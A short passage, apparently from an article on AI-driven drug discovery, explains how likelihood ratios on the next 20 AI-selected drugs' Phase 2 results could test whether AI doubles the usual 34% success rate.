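Readers can test the optimistic forecasts in the same way. AI that chose drugs twice as well would raise the usual Phase 2 success rate from 34% to 68%. If 12 of the next 20 AI-selected drugs passed, that result would be about 12 times as likely at the 68% rate as at the 34% rate. If only eight passed, the result would be about 23 times as likely at the 34% rate. Each trial takes about two and a half years, so the answer could be clear well before 2036.
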